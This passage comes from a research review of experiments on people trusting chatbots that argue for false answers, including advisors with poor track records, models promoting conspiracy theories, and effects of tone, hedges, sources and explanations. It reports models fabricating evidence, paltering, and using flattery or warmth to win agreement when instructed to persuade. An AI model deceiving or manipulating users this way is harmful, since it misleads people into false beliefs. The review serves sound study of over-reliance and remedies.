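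People did care about a chatbot's slant when they could choose which one to use. In the second experiment, 89% of liberals picked the left-leaning chatbot and 64% of conservatives picked the right-leaning one. All of these experiments concern American politics, so people in countries with different parties and news media may respond differently.

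## Conversations with a model that argues for a false answer

When people believe a chatbot's mistake, it is hard to tell what persuaded them. In the 2023 experiment, the claims that ChatGPT got wrong were also harder for people, and each person saw only a few wrong explanations. Researchers can avoid both problems by telling a model which answer to argue for. If they choose that answer at random, they can compare how often the model persuades people when it argues for the right answer and when it argues for a wrong one.

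The experiments below also measure a worst case, because the models were instructed to persuade people and usually allowed to lie, which is not how people normally encounter them. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines in guarding against foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports that popular chatbots mostly debunked falsehoods spread by other countries when NPR tested them. *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a test in which seven models were given the same false statement repeatedly. Even under this pressure, they affirmed it in only 0.08% to 12.3% of their replies, depending on the model. The experiments therefore show how far people will follow a model that argues for something false, but not how often they will encounter one.

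### Five conversations with an advisor

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, ran four experiments with lay participants. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions, half about physics and the rest about probability, logic and general facts. One asked whether the water level in a swimming pool rises or falls when someone in a canoe moves a rock from the canoe into the water. (It falls.) Participants rated their confidence in each answer, and overall they did no better than guessing. They then discussed five of the questions with an "advisor" in a chat window and answered those five again.

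The first four conversations gave the advisor a track record. It argued for the right answer every time with some people, half the time with others, and never with the rest. In the fifth conversation, it always argued against the person's original answer, whether that answer was right or wrong. The advisor counted as successful if the person ended up choosing its answer.

In Experiment 1, 123 students talked with advisors run on OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and saw the correct answer after each conversation. The final question was one that the student had been very unsure about. In that conversation, advisors that had always been right persuaded 95% of students, those that had been right half the time persuaded 80%, and those that had always been wrong persuaded 61%. In 24 of the final conversations, an advisor that had always been right argued for a false answer, and it persuaded the student in 23 of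 them (96%).

People this unsure might change their answer by chance. Jones and colleagues estimated the probability of that as (1 − c)/2, where c is the person's confidence from 0 to 1. It ranges from zero for someone who is certain to one half for someone with no idea. Average confidence on the final question was 0.21, so about 40% of students would have switched by chance. Clearly more than that switched even when the advisor had been wrong four times in a row.

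The final conversation also raised students' average confidence from 21% to 76%, while their accuracy went from 51% to 47%.

### What feedback changes

Experiment 2 repeated the first with 128 other students, but this time they were never shown the correct answers. Advisors that had always, sometimes and never been right now persuaded 90%, 88% and 89% of students, respectively. An advisor that had given four wrong answers in a row was therefore about as persuasive as one that had always been right.

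In Experiment 3, a harder test, 420 students were randomly assigned to get feedback or not. The final question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average. The advisor always argued for the wrong answer. Some students chatted with it, and others saw only a "hint", a single message naming the supposedly correct answer without argument. The table shows how many students ended up with the advisor's answer in the final conversation.

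| Final question | Feedback | Advisor had always been right | Advisor had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure, chat (Experiment 1) | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Unsure, chat (Experiment 2) | No | 90% | 89% |
| Sure and correct, chat (Experiment 3) | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Sure and correct, chat (Experiment 3) | No | 38% | 48% |
| Sure and correct, hint (Experiment 3) | Yes | 25% | 6% |
| Sure and correct, hint (Experiment 3) | No | 19% | 16% |

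The figures in the paper's summary (67% against 21% with feedback, and 38% against 48% without) come only from the chats in Experiment 3, so they are the shares of people whom a model persuaded to give up a correct answer they were almost certain of. They are lower than the rates in the first two experiments because people resist more when they are sure.

The ten-point gap between 38% and 48% could easily be due to chance, because the two groups had 97 people in total, so it does not show that people preferred the bad advisor. A rough calculation from the group sizes gives a plausible range from 30 points in favour of the bad advisor to 10 points in favour of the good one. That range includes a small benefit from a good record, but nothing close to the 46-point benefit among people who got feedback.

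Jones and colleagues conclude that people start with high trust in language models, lose it when they see errors, and seldom build it up. Most of their evidence fits this, but one result in the table does not. An advisor with a perfect record talked far more people out of a correct answer when feedback had confirmed that record (67%) than when it had not (38%), and a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance. So although feedback protected people from a bad advisor, it made them more likely to accept a good advisor's first mistake. Someone who has looked up several of a chatbot's answers and found them all correct is in a similar position.

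The hints also help with a question that the 2023 experiment left open: whether ChatGPT's reasoning persuaded people or they simply deferred to its verdict. In Experiment 3, chats won over 42% of people and hints 17%. A bare verdict moved some people who were almost certain they were right, but a model that could argue its case and answer objections moved more than twice as many. (A chat is not the same as a fixed explanation, so this doesn't settle how much the written explanations contributed in 2023.)

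### Language models against human advisors

Experiment 4 replaced some of the AI advisors with people. Jones and colleagues recruited 386 American adults through Prolific, and 263 of them made decisions with help from an advisor, either GPT-5 or another participant. The advisor had been right either every time or half the time, and everyone got feedback. Across all five conversations, people ended up with GPT-5's answer 83% of the time and the human advisor's answer 65% of the time.

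These two figures include conversations in which the advisor agreed with the person from the start, so some of the successes were people keeping their own answer. In the final conversation, where the advisor always disagreed, the success rates were about 71% for GPT-5 and 48% for human advisors, calculated from the published rates and group sizes. Both rates are lower than the first two figures, but the gap between them is at least as large.

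A good record helped GPT-5 far more than it helped human advisors. In the final conversation, GPT-5 persuaded 90% of people if it had always been right before and 55% if it had been right half the time. For human advisors, the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance. The human advisors were ordinary participants who had to defend whichever answer they were given, often without knowing why it might be right. Even when arguing for the truth, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, such as "Mount Everest isn't even a mile tall", compared with about 5% for GPT-5. People who later learned that such an advisor had been right may still have had little confidence in the advisor's next explanation. The comparison therefore shows only that GPT-5 was more persuasive than an uninformed stranger.

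The instructions called both kinds of advisor "an advisor". People who chatted with GPT-5 followed its advice, even though 94% of them correctly judged afterwards that it was an AI.

### Talking people into conspiracy theories

People have little at stake in a puzzle about a canoe, and they might be harder to mislead about politics or public events, where they have heard some of the arguments before. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) found that conversations with a language model lowered people's belief in conspiracy theories. The model argued only against the theories, so the result could mean that good evidence changes minds, or that language models can talk people into almost anything.

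In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model could raise or lower people's belief in conspiracy theories. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each described a conspiracy theory they were uncertain about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. A model then argued for or against the theory, and participants rated their belief again. An AI fact-checker classified 91% of the theories as false.

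| Model | Change in belief, model argued for the theory | Change in belief, model argued against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

In the first two rows, GPT-4o lowered belief by about 12 points when it argued against a theory, repeating the 2024 result, and raised it by about as much when it argued for one. Its ordinary safeguards made little difference, since the standard version tried to promote the theory in 97% of conversations. One participant initially thought it 49% likely that the government sprays "chemtrails" to control behaviour. After talking to standard GPT-4o, which made up evidence for the theory, the participant was 99% sure.

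These experiments had no control group that talked about something else, so part of each change in belief could come from being asked twice. But Costello and colleagues note that earlier experiments of the same kind had such a group, and its beliefs essentially did not change.

In the first experiment, people also rated the arguments for conspiracy theories as stronger and more informative than the arguments against them, and they rated the model arguing for the theories as less adversarial. This may be because its arguments supported something they already half believed. In the paper's analysis of all four experiments, however, the ratings favoured the debunking model, so it is unclear whether people generally prefer the model that misleads them.

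### Accuracy instructions and corrections

In the third experiment, Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments, whichever side it argued. This cut its ability to promote conspiracy theories by roughly two thirds and left its ability to debunk them about the same. The share of clearly false statements among the claims it made in support of the theories fell from 22.8% to 5.9%, according to an AI fact-checker with web access.

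Part of the improvement came from the 14.8% of conversations in which the model failed to argue for the theory, often because it began listing accurate facts and ended up arguing against it. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. When the model did argue for the theory, it was still about 64% as effective as it had been without the instruction. It could pick out suggestive facts and leave out their context, a technique known as *paltering*. Someone who checks an AI's answer one sentence at a time can therefore miss a false conclusion, because every sentence may be true.

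GPT-5.2 behaved this way without being told to. In the fourth experiment, the researchers gave four leading models of the time permission to invent evidence for a conspiracy theory. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 argued for the theory in 88 to 97% of conversations, but GPT-5.2 did so in only 21%. It usually argued against the theory, and people assigned to hear it promote one came away believing it 14 points less. Developers can therefore build a capable model that mostly refuses to mislead people in this way, but the developers of the other three models had not.

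Corrections also worked well. After the conversation, the researchers told people that the model had misled them, and a second AI conversation rebutted its false claims. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 19.2 points, to about 6 points below its starting level. The person who had been 99% sure about chemtrails ended at 10%. But these corrections were immediate, addressed the specific claims, and came with an admission that the earlier model had been wrong. Someone misled by a chatbot at home would have to come across a correction on their own, perhaps weeks later, and connect it with what the chatbot had told them.

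### A conversational manner

A chatbot's conversational style can make false information more believable, regardless of its arguments. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar told 477 people that they were testing a new AI health assistant, which then gave them false information in either a more or a less conversational style. One false claim was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*). People trusted the more conversational version more.

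Liao and Sundar attribute this to a "negative machine heuristic", the assumption that machines are mechanical and can't make subjective judgements or detect emotions. A chatty style seems to make people less likely to assume this. An earlier conference summary of the same experiment gave a different explanation, that a conversational chatbot feels more like a person who is present. The effect on trust is therefore better established than its cause. *The Decision to Verify* similarly found that warmth increased agreement with a chatbot's wrong answers.

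The experiment also tested ways to get people to check the assistant's answers. Some people saw a small warning icon, some had to click a button to verify the answer before going on, and some could choose whether to click, which nearly half did. Trust fell only among people who clicked; the icon alone did not lower it. People who chose to click may have been more doubtful to begin with, but this doesn't apply to those who had to click. Since the assistant always gave false information, the experiment can't show whether verifying helps people tell correct answers from false ones or makes them trust both less.

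In *Exploring User Behavior and Validation Proficiency in Assessing Responses*, links to authoritative sources helped users, but many still believed two deliberately wrong ChatGPT statements about medical symptoms. Falsehoods can also mislead people when they aren't the main subject of the conversation. PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* describes an experiment in which a chatbot slipped false details into conversations about an article that participants had just read. Participants formed more false memories and became less confident in their accurate ones.

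Jones and colleagues looked for the tactics that worked best across their 3,563 conversations. Early flattery from the model was correlated with successful persuasion, even after they controlled for how the person had opened the conversation. This doesn't show that flattery caused the persuasion, and GPT-5 was still very persuasive although it flattered people much less often than GPT-4.5. Participants who enjoy thinking hard were somewhat harder to persuade. Those who said they knew more about physics, logic or probability had answered more of the questions correctly but were no harder to persuade.

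### Does the truth have an advantage?

There is a good argument that questioning a model should help people detect a false answer, because a model defending a falsehood has to distort something and the questions may expose it. In one question from Jones and colleagues, a sourdough starter doubles in size every day for ten days. It reaches half its final size on day 9, but some models had to argue for day 5. GPT-4.5 admitted the right answer in 54% of these conversations. Across all questions, models conceded in 8% of conversations when assigned a false answer, and in one of 1,467 when assigned the correct one.

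Most falsehoods are easier to defend than that one, though. In the final conversations of Experiment 1, the advisor won over 82% of people when arguing for a falsehood and 76% when arguing for the truth, a difference well within chance. Experiment 2 also found no advantage for the truth in its final conversations. In Experiment 4, human advisors were much more persuasive when arguing for the truth, winning over 65% of people, compared with 33% when arguing for a falsehood. GPT-5 won over 78% with the truth and 63% with a falsehood, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06).

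People's confidence in their original answers explains much of this variation. Jones and colleagues combined 677 conversations in which the model disagreed with the person and its track record could not have distorted the comparison. Models won 81% of them when arguing for the truth and 71% when arguing for a falsehood. The estimated advantage of arguing for the truth was about 1 percentage point for people who had been 50% confident in their original answer and 17 points for those who had been 90% confident.

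Nearly all of that truth advantage came from people who already had the right answer. As their confidence rose from 50% to 90%, the predicted share whom a model could talk into the wrong answer fell from 82% to 60%. Confidence made much less difference among people who started with the wrong answer. So the advantage arose mainly because people who knew the right answer were harder to talk out of it, not because right answers were especially persuasive. This happened only in conversations. When people saw bare hints, there was no truth advantage, even among those who were sure.

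This also fits the conspiracy experiments, where every participant had chosen a theory they were unsure about. GPT-4o raised and lowered average belief equally well unless it had been told to be accurate. The newer models that followed their instructions did not consistently change beliefs more when debunking theories than when promoting them, and Claude Opus 4.6 changed beliefs somewhat more when promoting.

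Large shifts in belief were more common toward the truth than away from it, which the averages don't show. In the first experiment by Costello and colleagues, 16% of people who heard arguments against their theory moved at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard arguments for it. Promoting a theory tended to persuade many people that it might have some truth to it, while debunking persuaded a smaller number to abandon it.

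The clearest advantage for truth was in what people were willing to say in public. In the fourth experiment, people wrote a social media post about their theory and said whether they would share it. After a debunking conversation, the share who would post in favour of the theory fell by about 24 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22. After Claude or Grok had promoted the theory, the share who would post in favour rose by only about 9 points, which could be due to chance. People may take more care over a claim when their reputation depends on it. However, the experiment measured only what people said they would do, not what they actually posted.

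Even a real truth advantage might arise because models argue better for the answer they would give if asked neutrally, which was usually the true one in all of these experiments. Jones and colleagues point out that the truth would then have little advantage on questions the model gets wrong. Those questions matter most to someone relying on a model to check a claim. The advantage may also shrink as models improve. GPT-5 never conceded in 702 conversations, though the researchers had by then dropped the questions on which GPT-4.5 conceded most. Jones and colleagues also cite a 2024 experiment by Khan and colleagues in which more persuasive models had a weaker truth advantage when they argued alone. That study found stronger effects when two models debated each other, so there is some reason to keep testing contrastive explanations.

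Even when nobody has told a model to argue for a false answer, its mistakes can be as persuasive as its correct answers. He and colleagues found this in experiments where the model gave wrong verdicts on true headlines.

### When nobody reveals the answer

People who ask a chatbot about a rumour seldom find out later whether it was right, so their situation is more like Experiment 2 than Experiment 1. In Experiment 2, people learned nothing useful about whom to trust.

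People who test a chatbot on subjects they know well may not adjust their trust in it accordingly. In Experiment 3, the first four conversations were about questions on which people had felt sure. Among those who got no feedback, the model persuaded 81% of people who disagreed with it when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. Many people therefore resisted its false answers, but they were no less likely to follow the same advisor in the final conversation. Jones and colleagues suggest that people were confident enough to keep their own answer but not confident enough to conclude that the advisor was unreliable.

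Noticing that an advisor is unreliable may not stop people from following it either. In Experiment 1, students whose advisor was always wrong rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7, yet 61% of them had followed it in the final conversation. They also could not tell that the model had been told to mislead them, and thought honest mistakes about as likely as deliberate deception.

People might learn more from real use than from a single session of five short conversations. Participants had no money at stake, and a person who loses money on a chatbot's bad advice will probably remember it. Costello and colleagues found that people who used AI often were harder to persuade, and people who trusted it more were easier to persuade. Frequent users may have learned caution from seeing mistakes, but they may also differ from other people in ways unrelated to experience.

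The feedback people do get is also likely to be a biased sample. A chatbot can often look up published fact checks, so a person who compares its answers with them could see an excellent record and then rely on the chatbot for a new rumour that nobody has checked. Experiment 3 suggests that a confirmed good record makes a later mistake most persuasive.

People get some of the missing feedback immediately when they check an answer against an independent source. In *The Decision to Verify*, people who consulted additional AI sources tended to be more accurate, though some people always checked and others never did. People may also need to keep checking for as long as they use the tool. Participants studied by Rani and colleagues were no better at judging news without a chatbot's help after a month of conversations with one that always argued for the right answer.

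## Experiments on wording, sources and warnings

People who never find out whether a chatbot was right have to judge its answers by what they can see on the screen. Developers control much of this, since they can make answers longer or shorter, add a hedge or a confidence score, link to sources, or leave out the verdict. Researchers have varied these features one or two at a time to see which make people more likely to accept a wrong answer.

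### Length, detail and tone

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested whether people can tell how likely a model's answer is to be right by reading it. Their 301 lay participants each read a model's answers to 40 exam or trivia questions and estimated the probability that each answer was correct.

The models' internal confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than these estimates did. A model assigns a probability to each possible answer, which users normally don't see. For a randomly chosen pair of one right and one wrong answer, the models had given the right one a higher probability about 75 to 78% of the time. Participants who read the models' ordinary explanations rated the right one higher only about 59 to 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The explanations therefore left out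 most of the information in the models' probabilities that could have helped people decide which answers to doubt.

In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanations. Long ones were typically 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones 24 to 34. The shortest responses gave only the answer and the model's confidence in it. Longer explanations made people more confident in both right and wrong answers, but no better at telling them apart. People rated the right answer higher than the wrong one 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with none, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

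Detail and tone affect belief too. Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, asked 304 lay participants to judge 12 factual claims and 12 opinions, each before and after reading an AI response. Less detailed responses gave one fact and one citation, while more detailed ones gave at least two of each and some statistics. The tone was hedged ("I believe it might be Rio de Janeiro"), neutral, or emphatic (with words such as "undoubtedly").

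More detailed responses moved people's beliefs about 4 points further towards the AI's position on a 100-point scale. Sounding more certain did not always make the AI more persuasive. Neutral responses moved beliefs by 15.6 points on average, emphatic ones by 13.2 and hedged ones by 10.6, and emphatic responses were no better than hedged ones at getting people to change sides.

The AI was right about every factual claim, and participants' accuracy on those claims rose from 63% to 80%. The experiment can therefore show that people learn less from a correct answer when it is hedged, but not whether detail makes a wrong answer more convincing. The figures for tone also combine factual claims with opinions, which have no correct answer. The researchers excluded ten people who scored below 50% on the factual claims, which may have removed some of those who most resisted the AI.

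In 9.8% of cases, people also misunderstood which side the AI's answer supported. Some apparent under-reliance in experiments may therefore be misreading.

A friendly manner seems to increase agreement in general. In *The Decision to Verify*, 199 lay participants answered six multiple-choice questions with help from a chatbot based on GPT-4.1. The researchers chose questions on which online sources are confusing, such as which non-primate animals first recognised themselves in a mirror. The correct answer was bottlenose dolphins, but the chatbot told some people it was Asian elephants. Each person got three right and three wrong answers from the chatbot. One randomly chosen group saw them in plain language, while the other saw the same answers with emojis, emotional words and the opening "Amazing question!"

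The warm style roughly doubled the odds that people would choose the chatbot's answer when it was wrong (p = 0.030). The estimated effect was almost as large when the chatbot was right, though it narrowly missed significance (p = 0.057). The paper treats the first result as over-reliance caused by warmth, but the similar effects give little sign that warmth made wrong answers especially persuasive. People with the warm chatbot were not significantly less accurate when it was wrong, possibly because those who rejected its answer could still pick another wrong option.

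Participants could also check the chatbot's answers on any website, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened. 82 people looked up all six questions on ordinary websites, and 63 looked up none. People were about as likely to check a right answer as a wrong one. Those who consulted other AI tools were more accurate when the chatbot was right, but not clearly more accurate when it was wrong. Consulting a second AI may therefore have helped people trust correct answers more than it helped them catch errors.

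### Hedges and confidence scores

If a model's internal confidence is informative, one remedy is to show it to users. Steyvers and colleagues had models begin their explanations with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". To estimate the effect of always matching this wording to the model's internal confidence, they kept only the responses in which the two happened to match. With these responses, people's confidence in the answers was closer to the models' accuracy, and people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

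But participants, who also gave their own answers to the multiple-choice questions, did not get more of them right. Across these experiments, they chose the same answer as the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time.

Someone who doubts a model's answer to a four-option question still has to choose among the other three. When a claim is either true or false, rejecting one verdict leaves only the other. But if a model's hedged verdicts are right 60% of the time, someone who knows nothing about the subject should still accept them. A hedge can improve that person's decision only by prompting them to look for more evidence or put off deciding.

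Kim and some of the same colleagues had tested hedges in 2024, using medical questions and letting participants look things up. According to Wu and colleagues, first-person phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." reduced over-reliance on wrong answers. *The Decision to Verify* notes that people with AI help were still less accurate overall than people without it.

Marking the uncertain parts of an answer could show people what to check. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), which also used medical questions, some participants said that uncertainty cues on individual words worked as an "attention guide" for checking. Others trusted the AI anyway, and one said that "AI was enough". Many participants checked often even without cues, because they knew that AI makes mistakes. Broken or irrelevant links also made some of them suspicious.

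A confidence score can influence people even when it is uninformative. In their 2026 experiment, Warren and colleagues displayed a certainty percentage beside each of the AI's predictions. They chose the eight claims so that high-certainty predictions were right no more often than low-certainty ones. Participants still used the AI's prediction more often when its certainty was above 50% (63% of the time) than when it was lower (47%).

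People also disagree about what a confidence percentage means. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight chatbot users. Some read the percentage as the probability that the answer was right, while others read it as the proportion of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. Several switched between meanings during the interview. One thought that high confidence meant the chatbot had already checked the answer: "you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that".

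The same researchers then showed 5,151 American adults who used AI one chatbot exchange each, about gardening, maths or medicine. Each group saw either a confidence label, a percentage, icons for the sources, sources with wording that expressed confidence, or no indicator. The indicators had small effects on how people perceived the chatbot, and these effects disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right. People were sceptical of the medical answers whichever indicator they saw.

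Someone checking a rumour usually gets no such feedback, so the small initial effects are the relevant ones for them. However, participants only rated the chatbot and did not have to decide whether to act on its answer. The experiment therefore shows how indicators change impressions but does not directly measure over-reliance.

Confidence can even make people less likely to follow an AI's judgement. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) asked 373 people to judge whether personal accounts of surgery, car accidents and missed work deadlines were truthful. Participants saw judgements from a fictitious AI lie detector and learned its overall accuracy. They followed it more when its accuracy was 89% than when it was 54%. But they deviated more from individual judgements made with higher confidence, especially judgements that an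 account was a lie. Their changes either made the AI's judgements worse or did not improve them.

Loconte and colleagues found that people's overconfidence in their ability to spot lies explained part of this. They also suggest that people usually assume others are honest and expect bad social consequences from calling someone a liar. The slider participants used may also have contributed, since a person who avoids its ends will be furthest from the AI's most confident judgements, but that would not explain why they resisted accusations more than other judgements. Calling a claim about baseball false doesn't accuse anyone of lying, so people may resist less in ordinary fact-checking.

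### Sources beside the verdict

People have to take a model's confidence score on trust, but they can check a linked source. Kim and colleagues found that clickable sources made people rely more on right answers and less on wrong ones. Few other changes to an answer have had both effects.

This result is limited because, as Warren and colleagues point out, people opened at least one source only 22 to 28% of the time, and Kim and colleagues had vetted the sources for accuracy. Warren and colleagues suggest that the sources may have helped more by looking credible than through their content. That could explain why people accepted more right answers, but a credible-looking source should make wrong answers more believable too. The drop in over-reliance more likely came from people who opened a link and saw that it contradicted the answer. Opening a link would not help in this way if the page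 were wrong or out of date, like the PayPal page that named the company's former chief executive.

Kim and colleagues also found that people relied less on wrong answers when the explanation was inconsistent, as in the 2023 experiment. But developers can hardly add contradictions on purpose, and models that reason better will probably produce fewer of them.

In their 2026 experiment, Warren and colleagues made the evidence easier to reach by putting two documents on the same page as each verdict. One claim was that a windmill could spin until it fell apart without generating as much energy as it took to build. The AI called this false, and one document explained that the claim came from a misrepresented quotation. The original quotation said that a windmill on a good site could generate that much energy in three years or less.

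Overall, the 208 lay participants used 73.4% of the right predictions and 35.7% of the wrong ones, and the type of explanation made no significant difference.

| | Explanation of the verdict | Explanation of the AI's uncertainty | No real explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right predictions used | 76.1% | 71.4% | 72.8% |
| Wrong predictions used | 39.5% | 32.1% | 35.5% |
| People who opened every document | 57% | 55% | 83% |

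Overall, 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three opened none. The differences in the last row are too large to be chance, so participants seem to have used explanations in place of some of the reading. There was no clear sign that this led to more mistakes.

Over-reliance was low in the later experiment, whereas people in the 2023 experiment accepted 65% of ChatGPT's wrong verdicts when they saw only its explanations. The later experiment can't show whether the evidence made the difference, because every group had it. The task also differed. In early trials of the later experiment, people read the documents and largely ignored the AI, so the researchers stopped asking whether the claim was true and let people decline a prediction by choosing to do more research. Choosing more research is a safe way to avoid a wrong prediction, but people also chose it for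 more than a quarter of the right ones.

The researchers removed the names of the sources and told participants to treat the evidence as reasonably reliable. Some participants still tried to guess where it came from and took statistics as a sign of a respectable source, though invented statistics might have had the same effect.

### Evidence without the verdict

Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked lay participants to check individual sentences written by Gemini, Google's language model. An AI assistant searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about them, rated each sentence's accuracy and gave its confidence in the rating. Different groups saw different parts of this output. Unlike Warren and colleagues, Jain and colleagues also included a group that worked without it.

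The main results concern 280 sentences on which the assistant had low confidence and was right 60.5% of the time. People who saw just the search results and quotations did better than unaided people when the assistant's hidden rating was right (79.3% against 71.3%). They did no worse when it was wrong (64.0% against 61.5%, a difference that could be due to chance).

People who also saw the assistant's reasoning and rating reached 86% when it was right, but did significantly worse than unaided people when it was wrong. A rating with a confidence score but no reasoning also did significant harm. The harm from a rating alone narrowly missed significance, so this doesn't establish that showing only a rating is safer. Showing opposing arguments neither helped nor harmed, perhaps because the display contained so much text that people ignored it.

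Warnings did not prevent the harm. Participants saw warnings in several places that the summary and evidence could be misleading, and any rating shown was labeled as a prediction that could be incorrect. Every group that saw the assistant's output also saw warnings, so the experiment can't show whether the warnings reduced the harm.

The evidence could help even when the rating was wrong, because the assistant sometimes drew the wrong conclusion from useful material. The system also guaranteed that quotations matched the web pages word for word. ChatGPT had no such safeguard in the 2023 experiment, when it cited Wikipedia for an incorrect ranking of Joe Torre.

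These 280 sentences were an especially bad case for showing people the assistant's verdict, because it was wrong so often. On sentences where the assistant was more confident, some of the fuller displays worked better than evidence alone. The best arrangement let the assistant decide the cases it was confident about and gave the rest to people who saw evidence and decided each sentence by majority vote. This was right 91.3% of the time, compared with 87.7% for the assistant alone and 89.3% when the people had no evidence from the assistant. The researchers chose the confidence cut-off using the same sentences, so these gains may be somewhat smaller on new ones.

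The benefit of evidence also disappeared as people gained practice. Unaided participants' accuracy across all the sentences rose from 75.1% in the first round to 82.7% in a later one. By then, the assistant's evidence no longer clearly helped on the low-confidence sentences, and its full output made people less accurate than those working without help. Each round drew from the same pool of participants, but not all of them took part every time, so some of the improvement could be due to who took part.

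### When explanations help people catch errors

Not every experiment finds that explanations make people miss more errors. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 80 people ten logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Everyone saw ChatGPT-5's answers, six right and four wrong. The table shows how often each group of 20 agreed with the AI when it was right and how often they found the correct answer when it was wrong.

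| Shown with the AI's answer | Agreed when it was right | Found the correct answer when it was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| ChatGPT-5's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| An expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| The AI's probability for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

People who read ChatGPT-5's explanations did better in both columns and were more accurate than the AI, which was right on 60% of these questions. Participants in the 2023 experiment did not achieve this complementary performance.

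The type of question probably explains the difference. An LSAT question contains the information needed to answer it, so a reader can compare each step of an explanation with the text. A reader could also check the bad argument about Neptune this way, but careful reading would not have exposed the false claim about Torre. An explanation of an LSAT answer therefore makes the answer easier to check, and Fok and Weld would expect explanations to help in such cases.

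The results tended the other way on visual puzzles, where people worked out the missing panel in a pattern. People who saw a written explanation recovered from only 16.2% of the AI's errors, while those who saw its probability for each option recovered from 37.5%. The differences between groups fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.055). In a separate study of similar puzzles, 27 people first answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, and finally saw an explanation. The AI's answer raised their accuracy from 37% to 50%, and the explanation then raised their confidence but not their accuracy.

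The LSAT result needs repeating with more people. The gain from 27.5 to 47.5% is based on 22 and 38 correct answers out of 80, so the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from about 5 to 35 percentage points. The paper also reports the same test statistic for error recovery and overall accuracy, so one of them may be a copying mistake. No group answered the questions unaided, so the results can't show whether the AI's wrong answers did any harm. Even with the explanations, people failed to correct more than half of the errors.

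Palod and colleagues also used their exam problems to test *reasoning traces*, the text that some models write while working towards an answer. They conclude that traces persuade people to accept answers whether or not the answers are right, but their own figures are more favourable to traces.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 61% | about 54% |
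| Reasoning trace | 76% | about 54% |
| Summary of the trace | 65% | about 52% |
| Explanation defending the answer | 75% | about 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | about 47% |

With a reasoning trace, people accepted many more right answers and about the same share of wrong ones. Their overall accuracy was 60.4%, the same as with arguments for and against. The paper's main measure, *false trust*, is the share of accepted answers that were wrong. It was highest, at 47.3%, among people who saw no explanation. But each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so differences of up to roughly 14 points in the last column could easily be due to chance. The experiment doesn't establish whether traces mislead people.

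### What each remedy gains and loses

Many of these remedies make people more sceptical of right and wrong answers alike. Suppose a remedy raises accuracy by *g* percentage points on claims the model gets wrong and lowers it by *l* points on claims it gets right. If the model is right on a share *p* of all claims, the remedy raises overall accuracy only when

(1 − p)·g > p·l, or p < g / (g + l)

In an experiment by Palod and colleagues, showing people arguments for and against the model's answer, rather than only a defence of it, raised their accuracy by about 11 points when the model was wrong and lowered it by 7 when the model was right. Showing both sides would raise overall accuracy only if the model were right less than about 61% of the time. Warren and colleagues tested explanations of the AI's uncertainty instead of its verdict. The threshold for those explanations is about the same,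 but neither their effect when the AI was wrong nor their effect when it was right was clearly larger than chance.

If a model is right 95% of the time, a remedy would have to gain more than 19 points on wrong answers for each point it lost on right ones to help overall. Very few could do that, so as models improve, the most useful remedies will be those that lose nothing on right answers. A remedy that does lose points on right answers could still be worthwhile if believing a falsehood would do much more harm than doubting a truth.

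| Remedy | Effect when the model is wrong | Cost when the model is right |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence without a verdict, compared with no help (Jain and colleagues) | Accuracy 64.0% against 61.5%, within chance | None: 79.3% against 71.3%. But people who also saw the reasoning and rating reached 86% |
| Links to vetted sources (Kim and colleagues) | Less over-reliance | None: people relied more on right answers |
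| AI explanation of a logic question, compared with the answer alone (Cohen and colleagues) | 47.5% found the correct answer, against 27.5% | None: 89.2% agreed, against 62.5% |
| Probability for each option on the same questions (Cohen and colleagues) | 35.0% found the correct answer, against 27.5% | 55.0% agreed, against 62.5% |
| Arguments for and against, compared with a one-sided defence (Palod and colleagues) | 53% of wrong answers rejected, against 42% | 68% of right answers accepted, against 75% |
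| Explaining uncertainty instead of the verdict (Warren and colleagues) | 32.1% of wrong predictions used, against 39.5%, within chance | 71.4% of right predictions used, against 76.1%, within chance |
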